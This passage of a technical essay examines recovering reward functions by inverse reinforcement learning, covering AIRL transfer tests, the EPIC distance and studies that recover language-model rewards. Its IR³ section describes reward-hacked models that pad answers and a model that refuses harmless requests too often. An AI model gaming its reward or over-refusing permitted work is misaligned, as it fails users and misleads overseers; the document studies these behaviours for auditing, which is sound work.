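6. Train a new policy on the fitted reward, with the original penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and compare its summaries with the expert's.

For the second step, AIRL needs a change to its discriminator, which becomes

D = π₀(a|s) exp(f) / (π₀(a|s) exp(f) + π(a|s))

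Once the novice matches the expert, f equals log(π_E/π₀) and no longer reflects the reference policy's habits. The analyst would also set g to zero before the end marker and to R at the end marker, and keep h at zero for finished texts.

But AIRL may be harder than necessary. A developer who has both models' word probabilities can calculate the log-ratio of each summary and regress it on the four measures. An outsider who has only the texts can train a simple classifier to tell the expert's summaries from the reference policy's, using the same articles for both. If the reward depends only on the four measures, the weights of a logistic regression estimate w₁ to w₄, in units of β. Neither method needs a novice, so bad imitation can't make them fail. If AIRL disagreed with them on the control models, the adversarial training would be the first thing to suspect.

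Matched pairs are harder to make for summaries than for mathematics. Stretching a summary to almost three times its length adds facts or padding, and shortening a copied sentence by much drops facts or creates new word pairs. Hand-edited texts may also be so unlike either model's writing that their log-ratios mean little. It would be safer to draw many summaries from both models and select pairs that happen to differ in one property.

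Suitable controls can be built. The job-advertisement model had a known length penalty and cut the typical description by 93%. *Prompt-Based Length Controlled Generation with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes GPT-style models of three sizes that learned from a rule-based reward to hit requested lengths on CNN/Daily Mail. If the method found a large paraphrase weight in a control trained only for brevity, the analyst couldn't trust the same finding in the expert. The control with the unrelated reward would show how much apparent brevity or paraphrase the algorithm produces by itself. The analyst would need several training runs of each to tell a real difference from chance.

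The retraining test matters because a reward can fit existing summaries and still train a new policy to behave differently. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) added a length penalty to the reward used to train a small language model. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident and less accurate on open-ended questions. Their paper, *Reward Bias Substitution*, proves that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the problem to another feature, even if the analyst knows the true reward. The analyst can distinguish them by examining the newly trained policy's outputs and tracking other features as well as length.

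Lamparth and colleagues studied corrections to a reward, but the same gap affects a recovered reward. Two rewards may agree on all the expert's summaries but differ on the summaries a new policy would learn to write. For example, a policy trained on the fitted reward might match the expert in length and paraphrase but invent more facts. The fitted reward would then be missing something that constrains the expert, and its weights for brevity and paraphrase might be wrong too.

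## How closely do adversarially recovered rewards match the true reward in control tasks?

In control tasks, such as steering through a maze or making a simulated robot walk, researchers can check AIRL directly by training an expert on a known reward, showing AIRL only the expert's behaviour, and comparing the recovered reward with the true one. AIRL has recovered the true reward exactly in very small worlds, but in maze and walking tasks its rewards have ranged from nearly perfect to useless. Some of the useless rewards came from runs in which the policy AIRL trained copied the expert almost perfectly.

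### A distance that ignores shaping and scale

The simplest comparison is to sample some transitions, compute both rewards for each, and correlate them. Pearson correlation doesn't depend on units or added constants, which is mostly what we want, but potential shaping can change the correlation completely.

Suppose a world has two states, X and Y, the agent chooses the next state at every step, and the discount factor is 0.5. The first reward gives 1 point for each step that ends in Y. The second gives 2 points for each step that starts in Y and takes away 2 for each step that starts in X. The correlation between the two rewards across the four possible transitions is zero, yet both favour going to Y and staying there. This is because the second reward is twice the first plus a shaping term, with a potential of 4 for X and 0 for Y.

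Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC that removes shaping before it computes the correlation. It first converts each reward R to a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

S and S′ are independent random states, and A is a random action. The terms inside the brackets are average rewards for a step out of s′, out of s, and out of a random state. If shaping lowers the reward for every step out of s, it lowers the average for s by the same amount, and the two changes cancel.

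In the example, let both states be equally likely. Under the first reward, a step out of either state earns 0.5 on average, so the standard form is R + 0.25 − 0.5 − 0.25, or R − 0.5. Under the second, a step out of X earns −2 on average, a step out of Y earns 2, and the overall average is 0. For the step from X to Y, this gives −2 + 0.5 × 2 − (−2) − 0 = 1. The other transitions work the same way:

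| Transition | First reward | Second reward | First, standard form | Second, standard form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X to X | 0 | −2 | −0.5 | −1 |
| X to Y | 1 | −2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Y to X | 0 | 2 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Y to Y | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

The last column is twice the one before it, so the correlation ρ is now 1. The EPIC distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 here and would be 1 if the standard forms were exact opposites. The same formula gives 0.71 for the raw rewards.

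Another option is to correlate the total rewards of whole runs instead. Shaping then cancels if all runs share a start state and an end state. With random start states it may not, and Gleave and colleagues found that this method put two equivalent rewards 0.56 apart. They also tried searching for the closest reward equivalent to the recovered one, but the search often failed to find it and put the same pair 0.58 apart.

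### What a small distance guarantees

The measured distance between two rewards depends on which transitions are sampled. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage for a maze in which the agent must get around a wall. Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot far from the goal, where it is higher than at the goal. On the expert's own transitions, Mirage is 0.00005 from the true reward, because the expert rarely goes near that spot. On a mixture of expert and random moves, the distance is 0.40. New policies trained on Mirage score about −30 in the maze, while policies trained on the true reward score about −5. An analyst who compared the rewards only on the expert's transitions would therefore have approved a reward that trains a new policy to do the wrong thing.

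Sampling too widely causes a different problem. EPIC's averages pair states at random, so they can include impossible transitions, such as a jump across the maze. A learned reward has not been trained on these, so it may give them any value. For a summariser, nearly all pairs would be impossible, because each step only adds one word to the draft. DARD, a distance from 2022, accounts for the environment's dynamics when putting rewards in standard form. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses the related case where the sample contains few of the possible transitions, and its test cases include rewards from AIRL. *STARC* (2023) sets out a general framework for distances between rewards and shows that EPIC is equivalent to putting both rewards in standard form, scaling them to the same size, and taking half the distance between them.

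EPIC comes with a guarantee about behaviour. Take the best policy for the recovered reward and score it on the true reward R. Compared with the best policy for R, it loses at most

16K‖R‖D / (1 − γ)

where D is the EPIC distance, ‖R‖ is the typical size of the true reward, and K is at least 1 and grows if the sample under-represents the transitions that these two policies make. The guarantee covers environments with different dynamics too, provided that the sample covers what the policies do there. But it is weak. No two policies can differ by more than twice the largest reward divided by 1 − γ. So if the true reward has about the same size everywhere, the formula rules nothing out once D exceeds 0.125. There is also no guarantee in the other direction, since in an environment where actions have no effect even a completely wrong reward does no harm.

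### The retraining test

Before distances like EPIC, researchers usually judged a recovered reward by training a new policy on it. Gleave and colleagues describe two ways this test can go wrong.

Training a new policy on a recovered reward can fail to reveal that the reward is wrong. Suppose the true reward ranks three places A, B, C in that order, and the recovered reward ranks them A, C, B. A policy trained on either reward goes to A. If A later becomes unreachable, a policy trained on the recovered reward goes to C, the worst of the three. In another of the paper's examples, two rewards for a small grid lead to the same best route when every move succeeds. When the agent can slip, one of them makes it worth taking a penalty of 1 to avoid squares that carry a penalty of 4. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27, although retraining on the grid without slips would not reveal a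 difference.

The test can also fail a good reward, because the reinforcement learning algorithm may not find a policy that scores well on it. A developer who saw only the poor policy would not know whether the reward or the training was at fault.

Retraining in a changed environment catches some bad rewards that would pass in the original one. The AIRL paper relied mainly on this version.

### Exact recovery in small random worlds

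Fu and colleagues began with randomly generated worlds of 16 states and 4 actions. The agent earned a reward of 1 for acting in state 0 and nothing elsewhere, and every run began in state 1. They computed policies exactly, using soft value iteration, so that poor reinforcement learning couldn't distort the result.

AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant when its reward term g could depend only on the state, and a shaped version of it when g could also depend on the action. The expert's probabilities give 48 independent numbers, which can determine a reward for each of the 16 states but not for each of the 64 state-action pairs. The random dynamics also matter because each action leads to a different mix of next states, so the expert's preferences between actions reveal the relative value of those states.

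These were ideal conditions. The true reward did depend only on the state, and Fu and colleagues knew this when they restricted g.

### A moved wall and a disabled ant

They then tested transfer on two harder tasks. In the first, a point moves through a small maze to a goal. During AIRL's training it has to pass a wall on the left, and in the test it has to pass on the right. In the second, a four-legged robot called the ant learns to run forwards, and the test version has two of its front legs shrunk and disabled. In both, they trained a new policy on the recovered reward in the changed environment. The scores are averages over five runs:

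| What the test used | Changed maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL reward, state only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL reward, state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAIL's policy, without retraining | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, the state-only reward was almost as good as the true one. The new policy trained on the state-and-action reward followed the old route into the wall. GAIL, a related method that learns a policy but no usable reward, did no better.

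The ant's result is more mixed. With the state-only reward, it learned to turn to face forwards and crawl on its hind legs, which the demonstrations had not shown because the original expert ran sideways. It scored only 41% of what a policy trained on the true reward scored, so Fu and colleagues' claim that their restricted rewards produce optimal or near-optimal behaviour is fair for the maze but not for the ant. The retraining test can't show how much of this gap came from the reward and how much from training.

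They also compared AIRL with GAIL as a pure imitator, with 50 demonstrations and no change of environment:

| Policy | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | Half-Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | −179.6 | 1537.9 | 141.1 | 1811.2 |
| GAIL | −226.0 | 1358.7 | 140.2 | 1642.8 |
| AIRL, state and action | −204.7 | 1238.6 | 139.1 | 1839.8 |
| AIRL, state only | −221.5 | 1089.3 | 136.4 | 891.9 |
| Random | −654.5 | −108.1 | −11.5 | −988.4 |

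AIRL with the unrestricted reward imitated about as well as GAIL, even though that reward had failed both transfer tests. The state-only version imitated slightly worse on three tasks and much worse on Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner.

### Good imitation from a bad reward

Gleave and colleagues demonstrated this more clearly in their version of the maze. They measured the EPIC distance of several learned rewards from the true one, using three different samples of transitions, and then trained new policies on each reward. Two of the rewards came from other methods, one that fitted a network directly to the true reward's values and one that learned from comparisons between short stretches of behaviour.

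| Reward | EPIC distance from the true reward | Imitating policy | New policy, same maze | New policy, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | none | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Fitted to true values | 0.03 to 0.04 | none | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.06 to 0.10 | none | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.40 to 0.57 | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.78 to 0.93 | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

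The policies AIRL trained while learning its rewards did about as well as policies trained on the true reward, but new policies trained on the finished rewards failed badly, even in the original maze. The formula above converts the distances back into correlations. Once shaping had been removed, the state-only reward's correlation with the true reward was between 0.35 and 0.67. The state-and-action reward's correlation was between −0.20 and −0.73, so it tended to be high where the true reward was low.

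The comparison favours the other two methods because they could query the true reward on fresh transitions, while AIRL had only demonstrations. But AIRL had plenty of demonstrations (100,000 time steps), and Gleave and colleagues ran it five times and kept the run that scored best on the true reward. They attribute the failure to the recovered rewards being reasonable on the transitions the novice makes but wrong on those a policy makes when it starts from scratch. This fits Fu and colleagues' remark that rewards from the end of training can "forget" what they signalled to earlier novices.

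Fu and colleagues' nearly perfect state-only reward in a maze of the same kind is harder to explain. They used a linear function for g and tuned their settings with a grid search, while Gleave and colleagues used a small neural network and mostly kept a software package's defaults. *DERAIL* (2020), which tests reward-learning and imitation algorithms on simple diagnostic tasks that each isolate one capability, found performance to be "highly sensitive to implementation details".

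Michaud and colleagues found that learned rewards relied on accidental features and that existing interpretability tools often respond to irrelevant changes in a reward's output. A distance like EPIC ignores the changes that come from shaping and scale, but it doesn't show which features the reward depends on.

### The 2024 dispute over transfer

Several groups had reported that AIRL's rewards transferred poorly, including when they replaced its original reinforcement learning algorithm with a more efficient one, soft actor-critic (SAC). SAC adds an entropy bonus to the return and learns from old experience as well as new. Zhang, Liu and colleagues argued in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that SAC caused the poor transfer. They recommended training the novice with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns only from the current policy's experience, and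 using SAC only to train the new policy in the changed environment.

The transfer tests used three pairs of mazes and two altered ants, one with disabled legs and one with legs twice as long. When AIRL used PPO and retraining used SAC, the new policy performed nearly as well as one trained on the true reward in all five tests. When AIRL used SAC, the reward transferred poorly whichever algorithm was used for retraining. Yet SAC helped the novice learn to imitate faster and better on four standard robot tasks, so here too the change that improved imitation made the reward worse.

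The results also include a false alarm of the kind Gleave and colleagues had warned about. When PPO was also used for retraining, the recovered reward did well on only one of the five tests. The same reward could therefore look good or bad depending on the retraining algorithm.

The theory behind the recommendation is less convincing than the experiments. According to Zhang, Liu and colleagues, SAC's entropy bonus adds a term to the recovered reward that depends on how varied the expert's choices are in the next state. The term would be larger in magnitude at a junction, where the expert might go either way, than in a corridor, and it would be in the wrong place once someone moved the walls. But their theorem assumes an expert that maximises return alone. If that expert always took the single best of a few possible actions, its choices would not vary and the extra term would be zero. Fu and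 colleagues also used an entropy bonus in their maze, where the reward transferred well.

Two of the same researchers gave a different explanation later that year. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, blame the high variance of updates that learn from old experience. Their derivation multiplies each update by the ratio of the current policy's probability of an action to the old policy's. Standard SAC doesn't use that ratio, so the derivation may not apply to it.

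Both papers also propose a new condition on the environment to replace decomposability, the requirement in Fu and colleagues' theorem that chains of links join all the states. Let P be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the best policy, and I the identity matrix. The condition requires P − I to have rank |S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states, which means that only one of its rows is redundant. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou show that random tables almost always meet this condition when there are many states, and conclude that AIRL's framework doesn't cause poor transfer.

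As stated, the condition can't be sufficient. In a world with two states where every action leads to each state with probability one half, P − I has rank 1, as required. But the choice of action makes no difference, so the expert's behaviour reveals nothing about its reward. The proof averages over actions and so loses the comparison between them, which is what provides information about the reward. The random tables are also unlike a maze, because they let any state lead to almost any other. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou extend the result to tables with some obstacles, but in a maze nearly every entry is zero.

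*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that even correct conditions of this kind assume full knowledge of the expert's policy. It gives an example in which they no longer guarantee transfer when the observer has only a finite set of demonstrations, then proves guarantees that hold for finite data.

The practical recommendation also conflicts with the earlier maze results, because Gleave and colleagues used PPO inside AIRL and still got bad rewards. Training length may explain this. Gleave and colleagues stopped AIRL after a million steps, whereas Zhang, Liu and colleagues count the maze reward as learned only after four million steps, and the ant reward after nine million. The latter group's transfer results stayed good when measured at six points over the next million steps. If so, the novice in the earlier experiment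 learned to imitate the expert long before AIRL had learned a good reward. Rerunning that experiment for longer while tracking the EPIC distance would test this explanation.

### Methods that drop the contest

Newer methods, such as BC-IRL (2023), try to avoid these problems by changing how they learn the reward. According to Zhang, Liu and colleagues, maximum-entropy methods raise the reward around the demonstrations, while BC-IRL adjusts the reward so that a policy trained on it matches the demonstrations more closely. The difference matters when an agent starts away from the expert's path, because a reward that is high along that path and arbitrary elsewhere fits the data well but may not guide the agent.

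*Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (Chen, Zou and colleagues, 2025) argues that alternating between reward and policy updates often makes adversarial training unstable. Their method, PIRO, is not adversarial, and the framework behind it guarantees that each update makes the expert's behaviour at least as likely under the model as before. They report that PIRO matches or beats the best earlier methods at recovering rewards and imitating experts on simulated robots. They also applied it to real animal behaviour, where there is no known reward to compare with.

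If these results hold up, AIRL is no longer the obvious choice for this kind of work. But stable training doesn't remove the ambiguity of the reward, so a method can improve the fit at every step and still recover a shaped reward.

### Why imitation is the easier task

To train a novice, the discriminator only has to give a signal that improves the novice's current behaviour. That signal can change during training, and it can be wrong about transitions the novice no longer makes. A reward meant to explain the expert has to be right about all of these transitions at once. This is why Gleave and colleagues' novices could reach the expert's level even though the final rewards were bad enough that a new policy trained on them failed.

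The successes suggest that recovering a correct reward requires three conditions, which held in the random worlds and in Fu and colleagues' maze: the true reward depends only on the state, AIRL's reward does too, and the agent can reach the same state in different ways. The ant's transfer was only partial, which fits Qureshi and colleagues' point that rewards for walking robots normally depend on actions too. Text doesn't meet the third condition, the most useful of the three, because only one sequence of words leads to any given draft.

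Xie and colleagues' summariser study therefore had a bigger problem than its novice's low ROUGE score, because it did not freeze the reward and train a new novice on it from scratch. Without that test, even a novice that matched the expert would not have shown that the discriminator had learned the right reward.

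## How well can the training objective of a language model be recovered?

In tests where the training reward is known, researchers can usually recover a reward that ranks a language model's responses in much the same order as the original. The best published result is a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.89 with five known rewards. But much of the evidence comes from small models trained to avoid toxic language. In one experiment, a recovered reward did well on sampled text, but a new model trained on it wrote meaningless fragments.

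Most of this work dates from 2024 or later. It usually compares the expert's responses directly with the reference policy's, rather than training a novice against a discriminator as AIRL does.

### From a contest to a comparison

AIRL has to train a novice because it needs samples from a policy that gradually comes to resemble the expert. For a language model trained by reinforcement learning, a similar policy already exists: the reference policy, which writes fluent text from the start. An analyst can collect responses from both models once and fit a reward that scores the trained model's responses higher.

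The comparison takes less compute and is more stable than learning a reward and a policy together, because it trains only a reward model, on a fixed set of responses, and needs no novice. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that solving for both together takes a lot of compute for language models. Like the log-ratio, the comparison also removes the habits that the expert inherited from the reference policy. It scores whole responses, so it does not require dividing a reward among the words.

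The comparison requires the reference policy, which many outsiders can't obtain, and it scores the whole response without showing which words account for the score. It also lacks a novice whose training would expose weaknesses in the reward. If the reward overrates gibberish, for example, nothing corrects the mistake, because a fixed set of fluent responses contains no gibberish.

Researchers still use adversarial methods on language models, but to train them. Fanconi and colleagues' method, R-AIRL, learns a reward from worked solutions by people or other language models, then uses it to train models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on arithmetic, medical and general science questions. It beat supervised imitation in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset, counting the best of three reward versions for each. The reward also helped choose among sampled answers and find the step where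 a solution went wrong. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) sets up a similar contest, in which a critic learns to distinguish a reasoning model's answers from an expert's. Nobody appears to have published a study using AIRL to explain what a recent language model pursues.

R-AIRL's critic is an ordinary token classifier. Despite the method's name, it doesn't use AIRL's discriminator, which has separate terms for the novice's probabilities, the reward g and the state function h. A critic that only separates expert text from the model's own text tends to learn differences in style, so Fanconi and colleagues count the model's solution as good if its final answer matches the expert's, and they add corrupted expert solutions to the bad examples. This makes sense for training, where they know that the answer matters. An analyst who wants to find out what a model is optimising doesn't know which differences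 matter, and a preference for a certain style may be what the analyst is looking for.

R-AIRL also shows that rewards for individual tokens are hard to use. One 7-billion-parameter model solved 85.8% of grade-school arithmetic problems when the critic scored only the end of each solution, but 38.4% when it scored every token. Supervised imitation reached 70.1%.

### Four attempts to recover a known reward

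Four studies have tried to recover the reward behind a language model's reinforcement learning. One is the work on toxic language by Joselowitz and colleagues. Two more come from largely the same group. *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on pairs of responses that the recovered reward gets wrong, and *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) estimates how uncertain the recovered reward is. The fourth, *IR³*, also breaks the reward into features.

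| Study | Models | Known reward | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joselowitz and colleagues | Pythia, 70 and 410 million parameters | Toxicity classifier | Maximum margin |
| Patel and colleagues | Four models, 135 to 410 million parameters | Toxicity classifier | Maximum margin and maximum entropy, with extra weight on difficult pairs |
| Bou and colleagues | Seven models, 70 million to 8 billion parameters | Toxicity classifier; helpfulness reward model | Bayesian, with a linear reward |
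| *IR³* | Mainly Llama-2-7B | Five published reward models | Contrastive |

These methods all use the difference Δ between the recovered rewards of an expert response and a reference response. A maximum-margin method looks for a reward that makes Δ larger than a fixed margin. The maximum-entropy and Bayesian methods use Δ as evidence about which response came from the expert, and the probability of identifying it correctly is 1/(1 + exp(−Δ)), up to a scaling factor.

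*IR³* extends this to larger groups. For each prompt it takes one expert response y⁺ and four reference responses y₁⁻ to y₄⁻, and trains a reward network to pick out the expert's. The loss is

L = −log [ exp(R(y⁺)) / (exp(R(y⁺)) + Σⱼ exp(R(yⱼ⁻))) ]

This works without either model's word probabilities. The earlier summariser's training reward gave one point for rewording. Its reference policy reworded 10% of the time and the expert 23%. Suppose we have a copied summary and a reworded one, and know that one came from each model. The odds that the reworded one is the expert's are 0.23 × 0.90 to 0.77 × 0.10, which is about 2.7 to 1, or exp(1) to 1. A network that guesses as well as possible which summary is the expert's must therefore score the reworded one a point higher, which is the true difference in training reward. *IR³* proves that, in general, the reward is determined up to a constant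 for each prompt.

The maximum-margin method has no such guarantee. It can learn that rewording is better, but the size of the difference depends partly on the margin the analyst chose.

### Agreement with the known reward

*IR³* reports the strongest results. The last column of the table shows how often GPT-4 preferred a new policy trained on the recovered reward over the original expert. A value of 50% means GPT-4 had no overall preference.

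| Known reward model | Rank correlation | Pairs ranked the same way | Win rate after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-HH | 0.87 | 86.2% | 48.5% |
| UltraRM | 0.89 | 87.8% | 49.2% |
| RM-Safe | 0.86 | 85.5% | 47.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.88 | 87.1% | 48.9% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.81 | 83.8% | 45.8% |

According to the paper's introduction, the correlation is at least 0.89 in every case, but only one of the five cases reaches that figure. The correlation also depended on the amount of data, rising from 0.79 with 5,000 sets of responses to 0.89 with about 50,000, where it levelled off.

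These correlations depend on both how well the expert learned the known reward and how well the method recovered what the expert learned. A correlation of 0.81 could mean that the method made mistakes, or that it correctly described an expert that had learned only part of ArmoRM-8B's reward. The researchers had both models, so they could have separated these explanations by comparing the recovered reward with the log-ratio of each response. The paper doesn't specify whether the correlations compare responses to the same prompt or pool responses from all prompts. Pooling would be questionable because the method leaves each prompt's constant undetermined.

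Bou and colleagues' recovered reward scored the expert's response higher in 75% of pairs for a 1-billion-parameter model and in 77% for an 8-billion-parameter one. Even the true reward wouldn't favour the expert in every pair. In the summariser example, it would prefer the expert's summary in only about 57% of random pairs, counting ties as half, because both models usually copy. To judge these figures, we need to know how the true reward does on the same pairs.

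The same recovered rewards ranked a non-toxic text above a toxic one 83% of the time for the smaller model and 92% for the larger. When Bou and colleagues switched to a reward for helpfulness, the equivalent accuracy was 70% for both sizes. Toxicity is probably an easy case because it can often be identified from a single word.

Joselowitz and colleagues report that their recovered rewards classified 84% of test sentences correctly for the smaller model and 89% for the larger, slightly better than the original reward. But these rewards may not have been inferred from the expert's behaviour. The paper describes comparing responses from before and after reinforcement learning, but in its account of the main experiment, the reward is trained on 750 toxic and 750 non-toxic comments labelled by people. If so, the accuracy shows how well a simple classifier can learn toxicity from labels. The 84%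 also conflicts with an appendix, which reports that the smaller model's reward correctly classified 99.2% of non-toxic test sentences but only 50% of toxic ones. That gives an accuracy of about 75% on a test set with equal numbers of each.

Reinforcement learning had hardly changed how toxic one expert's responses were. The reward recovered from the smaller version of this expert classified sentences no better than chance. This is expected, because a comparison can't recover a reward that had almost no effect on behaviour.

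### When difficult pairs mislead

Patel and colleagues argue that pairs are most informative when the recovered reward prefers the reference response or scores the two responses almost equally. Their method gives these pairs more weight and trains an additional part of the reward on them. One version uses toxicity labels to help find mistakes, and the other relies only on the recovered reward. The table compares both versions with the standard methods on Pythia-410M. AUC is the chance of ranking a good example above a bad one. The STARC distance ignores differences in scale and added constants, and is 0 for a perfect match with the true reward.

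| Version | AUC, maximum margin | AUC, maximum entropy | STARC distance, maximum margin | STARC distance, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.894 | 0.885 | 0.686 | 0.709 |
| With toxicity labels | 0.904 | 0.909 | 0.669 | 0.628 |
| Without labels | 0.898 | 0.922 | 0.850 | 0.822 |

The paper's table shows that the version without labels was furthest from the true reward, although it was the best classifier. The text, however, says this version came closest. If both sets of scores followed a normal distribution, distances of 0.63 and 0.82 would correspond to correlations of about 0.80 and 0.66.

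A likely reason is that some of the "mistakes" are correct, because an expert sometimes writes the worse response. In the summariser example, the expert copies while the reference policy rewords in about 8% of pairs, and a correct reward should score the expert's summary lower in those pairs. Without labels, the method treats them as errors and adjusts the reward in the wrong direction.

Patel and colleagues also prove that the extra constraints reduce the number of rewards that fit. Any constraint that rules out a reward does this, and the proof doesn't show that the true reward is among those that remain.

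### How much ambiguity remains?

All the methods so far return a single reward, although others might fit the data as well. Joselowitz and colleagues, for example, saved the reward after each of 60 passes through the data and found eight that classified text about equally well but assigned different scores. Some penalised toxic text heavily, while others mainly rewarded non-toxic text. They see this as an advantage, since a developer can choose the reward that suits the task. But an analyst wants to know which reward the expert learned. Some of the differences may also reflect only an added constant or a change of scale.

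Bou and colleagues instead estimate a probability distribution over rewards. The reward is a weighted sum of features, R(y) = θ·φ(y), where φ(y) is the list of numbers that a frozen language model uses to represent the response, and θ is a list of weights. They start by assuming that each weight follows a normal distribution around zero, then use Bayes' theorem to favour weights under which the expert's responses score higher than the reference policy's. The resulting posterior has an average and a spread for each weight. A large spread means the data are compatible with many values of that weight.

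One study split the data into five rounds and used each round's posterior as the starting point for the next. It measured the remaining ambiguity with the log-determinant, the sum of the logarithms of the weights' variances. In a comparison on Llama-3.2-1B, the log-determinant was −196 after one round of inference and −897 after five, while accuracy on pairs barely changed (76.0% and 75.2%).

The fall of 701, which the paper calls a dramatic reduction, is summed over many weights. Llama-3.2-1B represents text with 2,048 numbers, so the standard deviation of a typical weight shrank by about 16%. A narrower posterior also isn't necessarily closer to the truth, since the expert's reward may not be a weighted sum of these features.

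The calculation probably also understates the uncertainty, because it treats the weights as independent. Suppose brevity and paraphrase nearly always occur together, so that the data determine the sum of their weights but not how to divide it. If the two weights have a correlation of −0.9 in the true posterior, an approximation that assumes independence reports only 44% of each weight's true standard deviation. The understatement would therefore be worst when trying to separate the weights of features that occur together, as with the summariser.

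Bou and colleagues also tried to detect shortcuts, meaning rewards that depend on irrelevant features. They inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and found that the recovered reward was more uncertain for the resulting responses. The variance of the reward distinguished responses to these prompts from the rest with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88, while a toxicity classifier did little better than chance. The variance also had a correlation of 0.989 with a response's distance from the training data.

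Most of that correlation follows from the formula. The variance of the reward is Σ φᵢ²σᵢ², where σᵢ is the standard deviation of weight i. Because the features have been shifted to average zero on the training data, this sum grows as a response moves away from the average in any direction. The probe is therefore a reasonable way to find text too unusual for the recovered reward to be trusted, but it doesn't show whether the expert learned a shortcut. To test that, one could train an expert on a reward that includes a known shortcut and see whether the recovered reward includes it too.

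### What happens after retraining

All four studies also trained new policies on the recovered rewards. In Patel and colleagues' experiment, about 6% of the new policy's responses were toxic with their method and 9% with standard IRL, compared with 4% when they used the true reward.

Joselowitz and colleagues' smaller model produced toxic text with a probability of 12.4% before reinforcement learning, 6.7% after training on the true reward, and 6.2% after training on the recovered reward. For the larger model, the figures were 23.7%, 22.2% and 22.3%. The larger model's match is weak evidence that the true reward was recovered, because training on the true reward had so little effect that many other rewards would have given a similar result.

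In the most revealing failure, Bou and colleagues trained a policy on the average reward from the first round, and it avoided toxic words by writing almost nothing meaningful. One entire completion was "Edit. And". Policies trained on rewards from later rounds wrote fluent, relevant text and reduced toxicity about as much as policies trained on the true reward. Single-round and five-round inference had nearly the same accuracy on pairs, so pairwise accuracy did not reveal the problem. Both rewards had only been used to compare text from two fluent models, and these data gave the method little basis for scoring fragments low.

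*IR³* compares its method with imitation learning and direct preference optimisation (DPO). Imitation learning trains the reference policy to reproduce the expert's responses. DPO trains the policy to favour the expert's responses over its own, without a separate reward model.

| Policy | Divergence from the expert | Score on the known reward | Win rate against the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.046 | 2.15 | 18.2% |
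| Imitation learning | 0.044 | 3.78 | 38.5% |
| Trained on the recovered reward | 0.024 | 4.41 | 48.1% |
| DPO | 0.018 | 4.52 | 49.6% |
| Expert | 0 | 4.55 | 50% |

The policy trained on the recovered reward achieved 94% of the expert's gain on the known reward but only about half of the expert's divergence from the reference policy. So it was about as good as the expert by the researchers' chosen measures but still behaved somewhat differently. DPO came closer to the expert on every measure, but it doesn't produce a separate reward that an analyst can examine.

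We can't tell how much of the remaining divergence comes from errors in the recovered reward. Two policies trained on the same true reward would also differ a little by chance, and the paper doesn't report how much. Training a second expert on the known reward would have provided that baseline. The paper also gives inconsistent values for several divergences, such as 0.58 in the text and 0.058 in a table, so they should be treated with some caution.

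### Breaking the reward into features

A reward network's output is still just a number. *IR³* tries to explain it with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites another network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The reward network's last step is a weighted sum, so this also divides the reward:

R̂(x, y) = Σ ωᵢ fᵢ(x, y) + c

Here x is the prompt, fᵢ is how strongly feature i is active in the response y, ωᵢ is that feature's weight in the reward, and c is a constant. In an invented example, a response might get 2.0 points for answering the question, 0.8 for restating it and 0.4 for padding.

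To find features that contribute to reward hacking, the researchers collect examples of hacked responses, which score well for bad reasons. They flag a feature if it raises the reward on these examples and its average contribution there is more than two standard deviations above normal. GPT-4o then reads the passages that most activate each flagged feature and describes what they have in common.

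For a model biased towards long answers, the method flagged 22 features, of which eight concerned verbose elaboration, six redundant restatement, five unnecessary caveats, and three padding with lists. A similar breakdown could be useful for a summariser, since it might distinguish summaries that are short because they omit caveats from those that are short because they avoid repetition. For a model that refused too many requests, the method flagged 19 features, such as stock refusals and hedging.

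The method needs 100 to 500 labelled examples of each kind of hacking, and the passages that GPT-4o describes come from the hacked examples, so the paper's claim that the method found these patterns without being told what to look for is only partly true. According to the paper's limitations section, this makes the method less useful for kinds of hacking that nobody has anticipated. For long answers, the flagged features were also only moderately better than a simple rule at detecting hacked responses, with an AUC of 0.88 against 0.79.

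Changing the reward provides better evidence. Further training that penalised the flagged features reduced the over-cautious model's refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while the model still refused about 90% of harmful ones. The features therefore had some connection with the behaviour, even if GPT-4o's descriptions of them are imprecise.

### What agreement on sampled responses leaves untested

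A recovered reward can have a high correlation on sampled responses and still be wrong about rare behaviour. Suppose an expert acts differently on one prompt in 10,000. A dataset of 50,000 prompts would contain about five such prompts, and a recovered reward that got all of them wrong would have almost the same correlation as one that got them right.

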